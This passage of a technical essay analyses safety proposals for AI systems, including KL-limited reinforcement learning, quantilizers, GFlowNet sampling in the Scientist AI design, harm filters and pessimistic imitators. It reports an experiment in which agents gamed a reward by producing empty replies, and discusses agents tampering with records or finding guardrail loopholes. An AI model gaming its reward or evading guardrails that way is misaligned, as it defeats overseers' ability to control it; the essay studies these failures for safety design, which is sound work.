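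The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing at all, rather than to be encouraging or helpful as one would hope with this reward. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and DistilBERT rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty turns use very few tokens, so the agents could fit many of these rewards into one conversation. They also changed the spacing between turns from two line breaks to one, which made room for more.

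The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the base model gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent took almost none of it. A 10-nat budget was too small for agents to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but they still used nearly all of it moving towards the same pattern, with moderate success.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of conversations from the different teachers. The table shows which teacher it preferred and how often, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

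| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agents | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agents | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budget. Empty replies stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Once an agent has used the divergence needed to switch to empty replies, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

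With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one real conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the agents were within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing it learned from. The theory predicts this, but the figure for real conversations is their guess, and nobody has counted.

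The paper acknowledges that the experiment leaves out one step of the argument. In the theorem, reward-seeking behaviour is simple because a short program can specify "find whatever gets the most reward". In the experiment, silence is simple regardless of the reward, and it was only by coincidence a good way to earn it. The paper also describes the base model and the training as too weak to show the full failure, and the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. The theorem is about an ideal imitator that no computer could run. The experiment is decent evidence that a language model leaves too much probability on simple, unusual behaviour and that an optimizer can find it. It is no evidence of how an agent would behave after an unprecedented event.

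### Objections and later work

The paper has since passed peer review and appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Its abstract still states that all leading language models use KL limits of this kind, which may no longer be true. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training methods omit the KL penalty. The theorem matters less for models trained this way, because it concerns the failure of a KL limit that their developers don't use.

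In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter questioned whether imitation is the weak point. The commenter argued that an agent in a completely new situation also has to work out what would earn reward there. If it can extrapolate from past rewards, the imitator can probably extrapolate normal behaviour from past behaviour. Another commenter replied that rewards extrapolate further than behaviour does. Someone might reasonably reward a system for winning a game of chess or curing malaria, even if it took steps the person would never have thought of.

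The reply seems right for goals that are easy to recognize once achieved, which are the goals people would most want to use a powerful optimizer for. But the objection somewhat weakens the theorem's practical relevance, because the theorem guarantees only that a dangerous policy exists within the limit, and a real agent would still have to find it.

A third participant compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them. They suggested checking whether an output looks normal at several scales, for instance by judging a summary of the conversation as well as each token. A summary such as "the teacher said nothing for the whole lesson" would look odd even if every blank line looked likely. They acknowledged that the idea would need testing.

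Even a safe base policy leaves developers with Jermyn's trade-off between power and safety, so solving the problem of imitation would not remove it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared its own method with one that keeps a policy close to a known safe policy. When the best policy differed a lot from the safe one, any penalty strong enough to stop the agent from exploiting its reward also stopped it from improving.

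### From imitators to theories

The copying argument also applies to the theories of the world that the Scientist AI would learn, though most of them have nothing to do with how a trusted person behaves. For any theory of chemistry, there is a copy that agrees with it until some new event and then treats a certain poisonous gas as harmless. If the exception takes s bits to state, such copies have at least 2⁻ˢ of the posterior until the event happens, whatever the data. This is a lower bound on the dangerous share, in addition to the upper bound P(D)/P(T).

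The floor may be very low. At ten bits a word, a six-word exception takes 60 bits, which gives it a share of about one in 10¹⁸. A single exception would break the standard of one in 10 million only if it took 23 bits or fewer. But there are many possible exceptions and their shares add up, so the true figure could be much higher, by an amount the theorem doesn't determine.

A low floor on the copies' posterior weight is far less of a problem for a sampler than for the agent in the theorem. If Δ is 40 bits and the copies have no more weight than the proof guarantees, a system that draws one model from the posterior would pick one of the copies made for a given event about once in a trillion draws. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise this to about one in 10 billion. An optimizer with a budget of 28 nats can choose the copies' behaviour every time. The theorem is therefore strong evidence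 against combining a Bayesian imitator with a powerful optimizer, but weak evidence against drawing from the posterior with mild selection.

The difference shrinks if a system selects repeatedly, since six separate choices with q = 0.01 can multiply a probability by a trillion. In the teaching experiment, the agents spread the improbability of their switch over several turns in this way. Each empty turn made the next one more likely under the base model, because the base model treated the agent's own behaviour as evidence about the teacher.

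The Scientist AI has some protection against this effect. In the 2026 design, developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset without adding its own answers, and it keeps no memory between questions. Someone could still include past outputs in the next question, as an agent built around the system probably would. If those outputs followed a dangerous theory, they could raise that theory's weight when the system answers, unless the question clearly marks them as the system's own outputs rather than observations of the world.

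Averaging gives further protection, because copies with a one-in-a-trillion share can change a forecast by at most one in a trillion. This holds for questions people ask for ordinary reasons. But a program that searches millions of plans for one forecast to be safe may find the new situations in which dangerous theories have gained the most weight. It would then be using the leftover probability much as Cohen and colleagues' agent does, and the average error would be a poor guide to the error in the plan it chose.

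## Drawing theories, experiments and plans in proportion to a score

The GFlowNets in the 2025 Scientist AI design draw options in proportion to their scores. This is milder than always taking the highest score, but it can still make rare options common if their scores are high enough.

### From scores to shares

When a proportional sampler draws from a list of options, the share of draws that comes from any set of them is:

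share = (number of options in the set × their average score) / (total score of all options)

Suppose a million ordinary plans score 1 each, and a thousand catastrophic plans score 50 each (invented numbers again). The ordinary plans have a total score of 1,000,000 and the catastrophic ones 50,000, so 4.8% of draws are catastrophic. If the system chose uniformly, the figure would be 0.1%.

The reweighting factor is the highest score divided by the average score. A quantilizer's factor is 1/q, so the average score divided by the highest works as an effective q. Here the average is about 1.05 and the highest is 50, which gives an effective q of 0.021 and a factor of about 48. The catastrophic plans all have the highest score, so they become about 48 times as likely as under the base distribution.

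Taylor's theorem implies that proportional sampling usually gets less useful results than quantilizing at the same worst-case risk. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is half the maximum, so the effective q is 0.5. The options a proportional sampler draws have an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for a quantilizer with q = 0.5.

Proportional sampling is also more sensitive than quantilizing to how designers set the scores. In the example above, adding 10 to every score would cut the proportional sampler's catastrophic share from 4.8% to about 0.5%, but it would not affect a quantilizer, which uses only the ranking. If one more plan were mistakenly given a score of a million, a proportional sampler would choose it 49% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.021 would choose it with probability at most 1 in 21,000. Designers can prevent this by capping the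 scores.

They may also want to favor high scores more strongly, because poor options can take up most of the draws if there are enough of them. A billion useless plans scoring 0.01 each would take up about 90% of the draws in the example. One way to favor high scores is to raise every score to a power greater than 1, which engineers call lowering the temperature. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that changing the temperature can turn GFlowNets into approximate optimizers. The table shows the effect on the original million ordinary and thousand catastrophic plans.

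| Power applied to the scores | Catastrophic share of draws | Effective q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform choice) | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.14 |
| 1 (proportional sampling) | 4.8% | 0.021 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.0010 |

A modest change in temperature can therefore turn a mild sampler into something close to a maximizer.

### Theories and explanations

For theories, the score is the prior times the likelihood, so drawing in proportion to it gives the posterior. Sharpening this distribution has mixed effects. It can help if, for example, a true theory has a thousand dangerous rivals, each with a thousandth of its score. Together the rivals get half the draws. Squaring the scores reduces each rival to a millionth of the true theory's score, and the rivals' combined share to about 0.1% of the draws.

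But sharpening also lowers the estimated risk of disasters that only improbable theories predict. If a theory with 10% of the posterior predicts a disaster and the theory with the other 90% predicts none, the average risk is 10%. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing reduces the first theory's weight, and therefore the estimated risk, to 1.2%. This is a good reason not to sharpen the posterior in a system that uses its theories to forecast harm.

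The system might also sample explanations while answering a question. The 2025 paper suggests a GFlowNet that looks for short explanations that reduce uncertainty in the answer. This score differs from the posterior and could be risky, since a false explanation can reduce uncertainty as much as a true one. In the 2026 design, the Explainer only proposes statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth".

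If the Predictor's probabilities were exact, it wouldn't matter which statements the Explainer proposed. The risk of harm is the risk if a statement is true times the chance that it is true, plus the risk if it is false times the chance that it is false, and this total is the same for every statement.

A real Predictor is approximate, so the choice can matter. Suppose it first estimates a 1% risk from opening a tank. The Explainer then proposes the statement "the tank contains peroxide". The Predictor assigns this a 10% chance of being true, and puts the risk at 50% if it is true and 1% if not, which raises the overall estimate to 5.9%. If the Explainer seldom proposes statements like this one, the system will often miss the danger even if it never treats a false statement as true.

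### Experiments chosen for their information

Bengio and colleagues propose in the 2025 paper that the Scientist AI also help choose experiments. The system would form several theories from existing data and suggest experiments to tell them apart. People would carry out or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data.

The score for an experiment is its expected information gain, which is how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the theories on average. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and only one implies that a certain mutation would let a virus spread through the air. Creating the mutated virus and testing it would show which theory is right, a gain of 1 bit. A computer simulation that gives the right answer 90% of the time would gain about 0.53 bits. A proportional sampler would therefore propose creating the virus almost twice as often as running the simulation,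 because the score doesn't include the harm the virus could do if it escaped.

Calculating this gain for every possible experiment would take too long, so the 2025 paper suggests training a neural network to estimate it from made-up examples:

1. Draw a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator.
2. Draw a theory relevant to that experiment from the posterior.
3. Draw a result for the experiment, assuming that the theory is correct.
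4. Compare how probable the result is under that theory with how probable it is on average over all theories. The logarithm of the ratio is the number the network learns to predict.

For example, if a result is certain under the drawn theory and has a 50% chance on average, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 1 bit. A second network, the experiment generator, then learns to propose experiments with higher estimated gain more often.

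The share formula shows how drawing experiments in proportion to their information gain could favor dangerous ones. If 10,000 routine experiments gain an average of 0.01 bits and 20 dangerous ones gain 1 bit each, the dangerous experiments make up 0.2% of the list but 17% of the draws. An experiment with two possible results can't gain more than 1 bit, which limits the reweighting factor. But Bengio and colleagues ask only that the probability increase with the gain, and a steeper rule would favor the dangerous experiments more. If an experiment's weight doubled with every extra 0.1 bits, about two thirds of the draws would be dangerous.

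Some dangerous experiments are likely to score high. People have avoided them, so there are few data on their results, and theories that agree about everything else may disagree about them. Far-fetched theories raise the score less. An experiment that would only confirm or rule out a theory with a weight of 0.1% yields at most 0.011 bits of information, so an experiment that only tests a strange exception the data can't exclude would usually score low.

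Unfortunately, useful safety tests can also have low scores. If a theory with a weight of 0.1% wrongly implies that a gas is harmless, a test to rule out the theory would have a low score, even if trusting it could kill people. To get the system to propose such tests, designers would have to score experiments by how much harm the results could prevent, as well as by how much information they provide.

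Bengio and colleagues recognize the danger and say that the Scientist AI should act as a guardrail on its own experiment generator to avoid dangerous or unethical proposals. They also warn that a system might try to tamper with the sources of its information. To prevent this, they exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and treat the system's own computations as outside the world that the experiment can affect. Both measures are sensible, but they are additions to the proposal, and the information score itself does not make dangerous experiments rare.

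### Plans drawn from a predictor

The Scientist AI can produce a plan because a user asks for one, or because someone builds an agent from it. Bengio explained how to build such an agent in his interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. One can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then use the answers to guide the choice of actions.

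Including the safety goal in the score can make catastrophic draws much rarer. Suppose a million ordinary plans are safe and each have a 1% chance of achieving the user's goal, while a thousand catastrophic plans each have a 50% chance. If the score counts only the user's goal, the catastrophic share is 4.8%, as before. If the predictor gives the catastrophic plans only a 1% chance of meeting the safety goal, their score falls from 50% to 0.5%, and their share of the draws falls to 0.05%, which is lower than under uniform choice. However, a catastrophic plan keeps its high score if the predictor wrongly rates it as safe.

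In the interview, Bengio worried mainly about training the policy (the part of the system that chooses actions) separately from the guardrail. A capable enough policy could find actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He would train one neural network to do both jobs and avoid optimizing the policy too hard where the guardrail is uncertain. This should keep plans with mistakenly high scores from getting most of the draws, provided the network can detect where its scores are likely to be wrong.

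The wording of the question also determines the base distribution. A designer could ask either of these:

- "Given that someone achieved this goal, which plan did they use?" The answer weights each plan by how likely people were to try it and by its chance of success.
- "If someone carried out this plan, would it achieve the goal?" The answer depends only on the plan's chance of success, and the base distribution is whatever list of plans the system asks about.

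Suppose one in ten engineers facing a problem would try a standard repair that works 20% of the time, and one in a billion would try a drastic measure that works 90% of the time. Under the first question, the standard repair is about 22 million times as probable as the drastic measure. Under the second, the drastic measure scores 4.5 times as high as the standard repair. If the drastic measure does terrible damage that the score leaves out, the first question gives much better protection.

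With the first question, safety comes from human behaviour, as Taylor had in mind. But the Scientist AI's designers want it not to imitate people. *AI Safety* argues that imitating human drives could explain some misbehaviour in current AI systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. An agent that doesn't imitate people may avoid these drives, but the evidence that people seldom choose catastrophic plans would no longer be a reason to think the agent is safe.

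A designer might be able to recover the human distribution. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that a good enough Predictor could also reproduce the word-by-word predictions of an ordinary language model, because the training data still record who wrote what. The designer could then ask it what a careful engineer would propose and select mildly among the answers. The base distribution would be a model of human proposals, with the weaknesses that Cohen and colleagues found in such models. The simplicity prior over theories would affect it only indirectly.

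### A simplicity prior over plans

Designers could instead apply the simplicity prior to plans, so that a plan of L bits has a probability of 2⁻ᴸ before selection. Bengio and colleagues propose the prior only for theories, but extending it to plans is natural. One critic argued on an online forum that a quantilizer with this base distribution performs about as well as an optimizer restricted to short plans, and concluded that quantilizers are a failure.

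The argument has two halves. The first shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the restricted optimizer:

1. Take the best plan of at most n bits. Its probability is at least 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Set q = 2⁻ⁿ and go down the ranking from the top until the plans passed hold a total probability of q.
3. The best short plan has at least that much probability on its own, so the cut-off comes no later than this plan.
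4. Everything the quantilizer can draw is therefore at least as good as the best short plan.

The second half shows that the optimizer can match the quantilizer if it has a few extra bits:

1. Write a short program that produces a long list of plans that look like random draws from the base distribution.
2. About one plan in 2ⁿ on this list is in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the first one should appear somewhere in the first few times 2ⁿ entries.
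3. Its position on the list takes about n bits to write down.
4. "Run the program and carry out the plan at this position" is then a plan of little more than n bits, and the optimizer can choose it or something better.

Both halves seem sound, apart from some small encoding overhead. In the second half, for example, the list needs ten times 2ⁿ entries to reduce the chance of missing every good plan to about one in 20,000, which adds about three bits.

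But equal performance doesn't imply equal safety. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ multiplies probabilities by up to 2ⁿ, so a catastrophic plan of L bits has a probability of at most 2ⁿ⁻ᴸ. This limit is about one in 17 million if the catastrophic plan is 24 bits longer than the n-bit useful plan, and about one in 1,000 if it is 10 bits longer. If it is the same length or shorter, the limit is 100%, and the quantilizer gives no protection.

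The critic is right to worry about this base distribution, because many catastrophic plans are short. A plan's length is the length of its instructions, and short instructions can start very long computations. The critic gives the example of a plan to walk to a computer and type in a program. Suppose "build a machine that maximizes the score" takes 60 bits, and the plan the designers hope for takes 100. If building the maximizer ranks highest, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ will choose that plan every time.

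If there are many good plans, q needn't be so small. If about a billion (2³⁰) plans of 50 bits would work, together they have a probability of 2⁻²⁰. Then q = 2⁻²⁰ is enough, and a single catastrophic plan of 50 bits has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn. But catastrophic plans may have just as many variants, so safety depends on how their total probability compares with that of the good plans, as it does for theories.

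The argument gives a good reason not to use a base distribution that favors short plans, but it is much weaker against quantilizers with other base distributions. Its first half works only if every short plan has a high probability. "Sell everything at once" is a short plan, but a base distribution that imitates human traders can still give it a probability of one in a billion. The second half works for any distribution that a short program can sample from, but it shows only that an optimizer could do as well as the quantilizer, not that the quantilizer would be as dangerous as the optimizer.

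### Many draws and many steps

With a catastrophic share of 4.8%, the chance of at least one catastrophic plan in 20 draws is 62%. The risk is the same whether someone carries out all 20 plans or a program carries out only the highest-scoring one, because the catastrophic plans in the example outscore all the others. Keeping the best of several draws therefore undoes much of the benefit of sampling proportionally.

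A dissatisfied user can have a similar effect, strengthening the selection without changing the sampler. Suppose someone keeps asking for another plan until one looks impressive, and that 1% of the ordinary plans and all the catastrophic ones do. The ordinary plans' total score of 1,000,000 then counts for only 10,000, against 50,000 for the catastrophic plans, so the user accepts a catastrophic plan 83% of the time.

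These calculations assume that the catastrophic share is known. In practice, it depends on how training turned out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training produced a sampler with a 10% catastrophic share, and otherwise the share is zero. The average risk per draw is 0.1%. If each draw carried that risk independently, 1,000 draws would have a 63% chance of including a catastrophe. Here the chance is only about 1%, because all the draws come from the same sampler, and there is a 99% chance that its catastrophic share is zero. But a bad sampler would produce about 100 catastrophic plans in those 1,000 draws. Switching it off after the first catastrophe would help only if people survived that catastrophe and recognized it as one.

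Another problem is that a plan with many steps can be very unusual even when each step looks normal. Suppose a plan to restructure a company's accounts has 20 steps, and half of the accountants who reach each step would take it. Only about one accountant in a million would carry out the whole plan. But if a check approved every step that at least 10% of the accountants who reached it would take, it would approve the whole plan.

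The danger comes from selecting each step separately, as in Taylor's trading example. Here, that could make a harmful plan up to a million times as likely. Rarity alone isn't a sign of danger, since almost any specific plan of 20 steps is rare.

GFlowNets have an advantage here because they build an object piece by piece but are trained on the score of the finished object. If training succeeds, a complete plan's probability depends on its total score, so selection pressure need not compound with each added step. The advantage disappears if an outside program requests one step at a time and chooses each by that step's score.

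Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their 2026 paper. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount, but many acceptable answers could still add up to a large effect. If 100 answers each raised the odds of harm by 4%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would end up about 50 times as high. To keep the odds from more than doubling, the limit for each answer would have to be about 0.7%. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers in this way, but leaves open how the effects of separate answers combine. Its case for safety therefore also relies on the assumption of guardrail adequacy, which covers the whole series of answers and doesn't follow from the limit on each one.

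### Errors in the trained sampler

So far we have assumed that the sampler draws options in exactly the right proportions. A trained network will only approximate them, and Bengio and colleagues described two kinds of error in 2025. The network may miss a whole region of good options, or find the region but get its shape wrong.

If a sampler misses a harmless region, it draws the remaining options more often, including any catastrophic ones. If the network in the first example never learned to produce 900,000 of the million ordinary plans, the catastrophic share would rise from 4.8% to 33%. Missing the catastrophic plans would be safer, since their share would fall to zero. But missing theories that predict harm can be dangerous, because the sampler then underestimates the risk. Suppose theories with a total weight of 10% put the risk of an experiment at 20%, and the rest put it at zero.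 The correct average is 2%, but a sampler that missed the first group would give an estimate of zero.

When the network draws a region's plans too often or too rarely, the region's share changes gradually with the size of the error. If it drew catastrophic plans eight times as often as their scores justified, relative to ordinary ones, their share would be 29% instead of 4.8%. A program can correct this by comparing each drawn plan's score with the probability that the network gave the plan, and discarding overrepresented plans more often. Here it would keep catastrophic plans one eighth as often as ordinary ones, which would bring their share back to 4.8%. This kind of error is easier to fix than a failure to draw some plans at all, because discarding can't restore missing plans.

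Errors are hardest to detect in very rare regions. Suppose the correct catastrophic share is one in 10 million, the standard for a quantilizer that makes 1,000 draws with q = 0.01. Even if the network's distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.1% of the correct one, its catastrophic share could be about 0.1%, which is 10,000 times too high. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then raise the risk per draw to about 10%. Ordinary training would do little to correct this, because the region comes up only about once in 10 million draws.

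GFlowNet training lets designers train on some regions more often than the network would visit them by itself, and Bengio and colleagues suggest concentrating on regions where the approximation is poor. For the Predictor, the 2026 paper requires that questions about harm make up a significant part of the training. Both measures should help with dangers that designers can describe in advance. The 2025 paper also proposes confidence intervals around the network's estimates, with stricter safety thresholds where the intervals are wide. These intervals can identify options with uncertain estimates, but they can't reveal a theory that the network has never found.

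More computing power should reduce all of these errors, because a GFlowNet can keep generating its own training examples, but the 2026 paper accepts that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. How much these errors matter depends on how plans are selected. Suppose the Predictor mistakenly gives a perfect score to one plan in a million, each of these plans would be catastrophic, and the other plans score 0.01 on average. A list of 10 million plans would contain about ten of the overrated ones. A maximizer would always choose one of these, whereas a proportional sampler would choose one about once in 10,000 draws.

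## Filters and cautious weightings that could supply the missing safety

Even if catastrophic plans are too common in a distribution for unfiltered sampling to be safe, a harm filter can check each plan before anyone carries it out. If the filter is good enough, the distribution doesn't have to be safe by itself.

### What a filter does to the dangerous share

Suppose that one proposed plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the filter misses 1% of the dangerous plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. Out of a million proposals, 1,000 are dangerous and 10 of these get through, along with 949,050 safe plans. About 1 in 95,000 accepted plans is dangerous. The table shows how much this fraction depends on the miss rate.

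| Miss rate | Dangerous plans accepted per million proposals | Dangerous share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | About 1 in 95,000 |
| 10% | 100 | About 1 in 9,500 |
| 50% | 500 | About 1 in 1,900 |
| 100% | 1,000 | About 1 in 950 |

(A filter that misses every dangerous plan is slightly worse than none, because it still rejects some safe ones.)

A filter multiplies the odds that a plan is dangerous by the miss rate divided by the fraction of safe plans it accepts. For this filter, that factor is 0.01/0.95, or about 1/95. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs a dangerous share of at most one in 10 million to keep its total risk over 1,000 draws to 1%. If it draws only from plans that passed the filter, the original share can be as high as about one in 105,000. A share of one in 1,000 is still about 100 times too high.

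Rejecting too many safe plans can also be dangerous. If the filter still misses 1% of dangerous plans but rejects 99.9% of safe ones, only 999 safe plans per million proposed get through, and about 1 in 100 accepted plans is dangerous, ten times the share without a filter. Rejecting safe plans does no harm if people give up after a rejection, but it does if a program keeps proposing plans until one passes.

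Measuring the filter's miss rate takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, testers need to see the filter catch about 300 dangerous plans in a row. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, they have to examine about 300,000 proposals to find that many. They could write dangerous plans themselves, but the filter might catch those more easily than the ones the system produces.

### The most alarming plausible theory

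In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues looked for a filter that would not underestimate the true risk, even though nobody knows which theory is true. When several theories fit the data and one of them is true, averaging their predictions may underestimate the risk if most of the theories predict less harm than the true one. Using the highest estimate avoids this, because the true theory's estimate is never higher than that.

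Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the filter has to take their posterior weights into account. The simplest version of the method assumes independent data, which means that every observation comes from the same distribution, whatever the earlier observations were. It also assumes that the true theory has some prior weight and that no two theories make identical predictions about the observations. The posterior then converges on the true theory. The filter uses a "cautious" theory, the one with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one:

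1. The cautious theory has the highest product of weight and predicted harm, so its product is at least as high as the true theory's.
2. After enough data, the true theory has the most weight, so the cautious theory's weight is no higher.
3. The cautious theory must therefore predict at least as much harm.

The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and its assumptions exclude some of the most worrying theories. They exclude a theory that makes the same predictions as the truth about everything observable and differs only about harm. They also exclude a theory that departs from the truth only after some new event, because its observations wouldn't all come from one distribution.

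For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use an earlier result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight P(T). The true risk is therefore at most the highest product of any theory's posterior weight and predicted harm, divided by δP(T). This bound is usually too loose to be useful. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024 and δ is 5%, the bound is 20,480 times the highest product, so it exceeds 100% unless that product is below about 0.005%.

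Keeping a set of plausible theories and using the highest risk that any of them predicts gives a better bound. A theory belongs to the set if, when theories are ranked from most to least probable, its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is less than δP(T), where T is the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains T at every step, so the highest risk estimate in the set is never below the true risk.

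Suppose there are three theories about an action (with invented numbers):

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous theory | 95% | 0% |
| The true theory | 4% | 30% |
| An alarmist theory | 1% | 90% |

The average risk is 2.1%, so a filter that compared the average with a 5% threshold would allow the action. With α = 2%, the plausible set contains the first two theories. The highest estimate in that set is 30%, so a filter that uses the highest estimate blocks the action. With α = 0.5%, the set also includes the alarmist theory, and the highest estimate rises to 90%.

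The cautious filter's guarantee requires the true theory to have enough weight, and it can hold even if a dangerous theory has 95% of the posterior. Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers instead requires bad options to have very little weight. A simplicity prior that fails Taylor's requirement could therefore still meet the filter's.

However, the filter may block nearly everything. If the true theory takes 100 bits and δ is 1%, α has to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁷. Adding "but this action will cause a disaster" to the leading theory takes 70 bits, at ten bits a word, so the new theory has 2⁻⁷⁰ of the leading theory's weight. If the leading theory has most of the posterior, the new one easily qualifies for the plausible set. The filter then blocks that action, and every other action for the same reason. Designers can avoid this by raising α, but then they lose the guarantee.

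Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful and still be consistent with any amount of data. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Demonstrations would refute theories that wrongly classify the mentor's actions as harmful, but they would help less with new actions, which people would most want the system to find.

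The cautious set does help with the problem of faulty records, where one theory predicts actual harm and its rival predicts recorded harm. For a small enough α, both theories are likely to remain in the set until the records first fail. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, a filter that uses the highest harm estimate in the set can block the first attempt.

### A slot machine that explodes

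Bengio and colleagues tested these filters on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent could see which of ten features each arm had, but it didn't know which features paid out. It therefore started with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely theories. The agent updated its beliefs after each pull and favoured arms that it expected to pay well. Since its choices depended on earlier results, the data were not independent.

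If a single payout exceeded a fixed limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended. Otherwise the episode ended after 25 pulls, or earlier if the filter rejected every arm. Payouts varied around each arm's average, and the limit was the best arm's expected average payout. Each pull of an arm with exactly that average had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The most rewarding arms were therefore the most dangerous, which was meant to resemble cases where profit conflicts with safety.

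The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four filters, using several thresholds for rejecting an arm:

- A filter that knew the true theory had almost no explosions at low thresholds but many at a threshold of 10%. This is unsurprising, since an agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls would have a 93% chance of an explosion.
- A filter that averaged over all the theories had no explosions at low thresholds and frequent ones at higher thresholds. It generally earned less than the filter that knew the truth.
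- The plausible-set filter depended heavily on α. With α close to 1 it rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0 it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.
- The filter designed for independent data was about as conservative as the plausible-set filter with a low α.

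The true theory's prior weight was 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee required α to be below 1/20,480. With larger values of α, the plausible-set filter's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than guaranteed, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large, so a filter can be right most of the time and still fail on the most dangerous actions.

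The experiment gives little reason to prefer the plausible-set filter to averaging. But it didn't test the case where caution should help most, because every theory used the same rule for explosions and none was built to conceal harm. It also used 1,024 theories, few enough that the posterior was easy to compute.

A real system would have to approximate the posterior and search for a cautious theory in the time available for a decision. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks for both jobs. They also hope to replace complete theories with partial ones, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong, and to let people describe harm in ordinary language. Because the networks would make mistakes, another of their open problems is how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

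### An imitator that asks for help

A similar method can make the base distribution itself more cautious. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda developed a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible model of a trusted person. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues proposed using this imitator as a base policy for reinforcement learning, to solve the problem they had found with ordinary Bayesian imitators in new situations.

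The plausible models are the ones that pass the α test described above. If M is the set of these models, the imitator's probability for an action x after a history h is:

ν_α(x | h) = the minimum of ν(x | h) over all models ν in M

Suppose three models of a pump operator are plausible:

| | Wait | Repair the pump | Switch off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 49% | 1% |
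| Model C | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 30% | 40% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to only 70%, and it asks a person for help the other 30% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the models equal weight would switch off the alarm 3.7% of the time, even if model A were correct.

The guarantee again depends on the correct model having enough weight. If α is less than δ times that model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the correct model always stays in the set. In that case, by Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper, any policy within a KL divergence of b from the pessimistic imitator is also within b of the trusted person. This is because the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, and lowering the base probabilities can only increase a policy's divergence from them. If the person would never do something, no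 policy with a finite divergence from the imitator will do it either.

Taking the minimum instead of an average prevents the failure described in the paper's first theorem, where altered copies of good models contributed a little probability that the agent could exploit. Adding such a copy can raise the average probability of a dangerous action but never the minimum. Cohen and colleagues summarize the new principle as "Don't do anything I might never do".

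The same reasoning applies to quantilizers, because the base probability that a quantilizer multiplies is no higher than the trusted person's. If the person has a one in a billion chance of choosing a catastrophic action, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10 million chance. But it must assign any missing probability to asking for help instead of scaling up what remains. If the imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.1%, scaling them to 100% would make every action 1,000 times as likely.

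The main drawback is that the imitator may rule out every action. If one plausible model assigns probability one to the operator waiting and another assigns probability one to the operator repairing the pump, the minimum probability across the models is zero for every action. Every policy is then infinitely far from the imitator, and the system can only ask for help. This is more likely in new situations, because models that make the same predictions about the operator in familiar situations may make different ones in new situations. Pausing is reasonable if the operator is nearby, but it could be dangerous if the system is driving a car at high speed.

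Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the imitator asks less often over time. The cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite total. This rules out a constant 10% chance of asking, which would add 0.001 at every step. But the probability could still fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps, the imitator would then have a 0.1% chance of asking at each step, but it would have asked about 2,000 times, and the requests would never stop.

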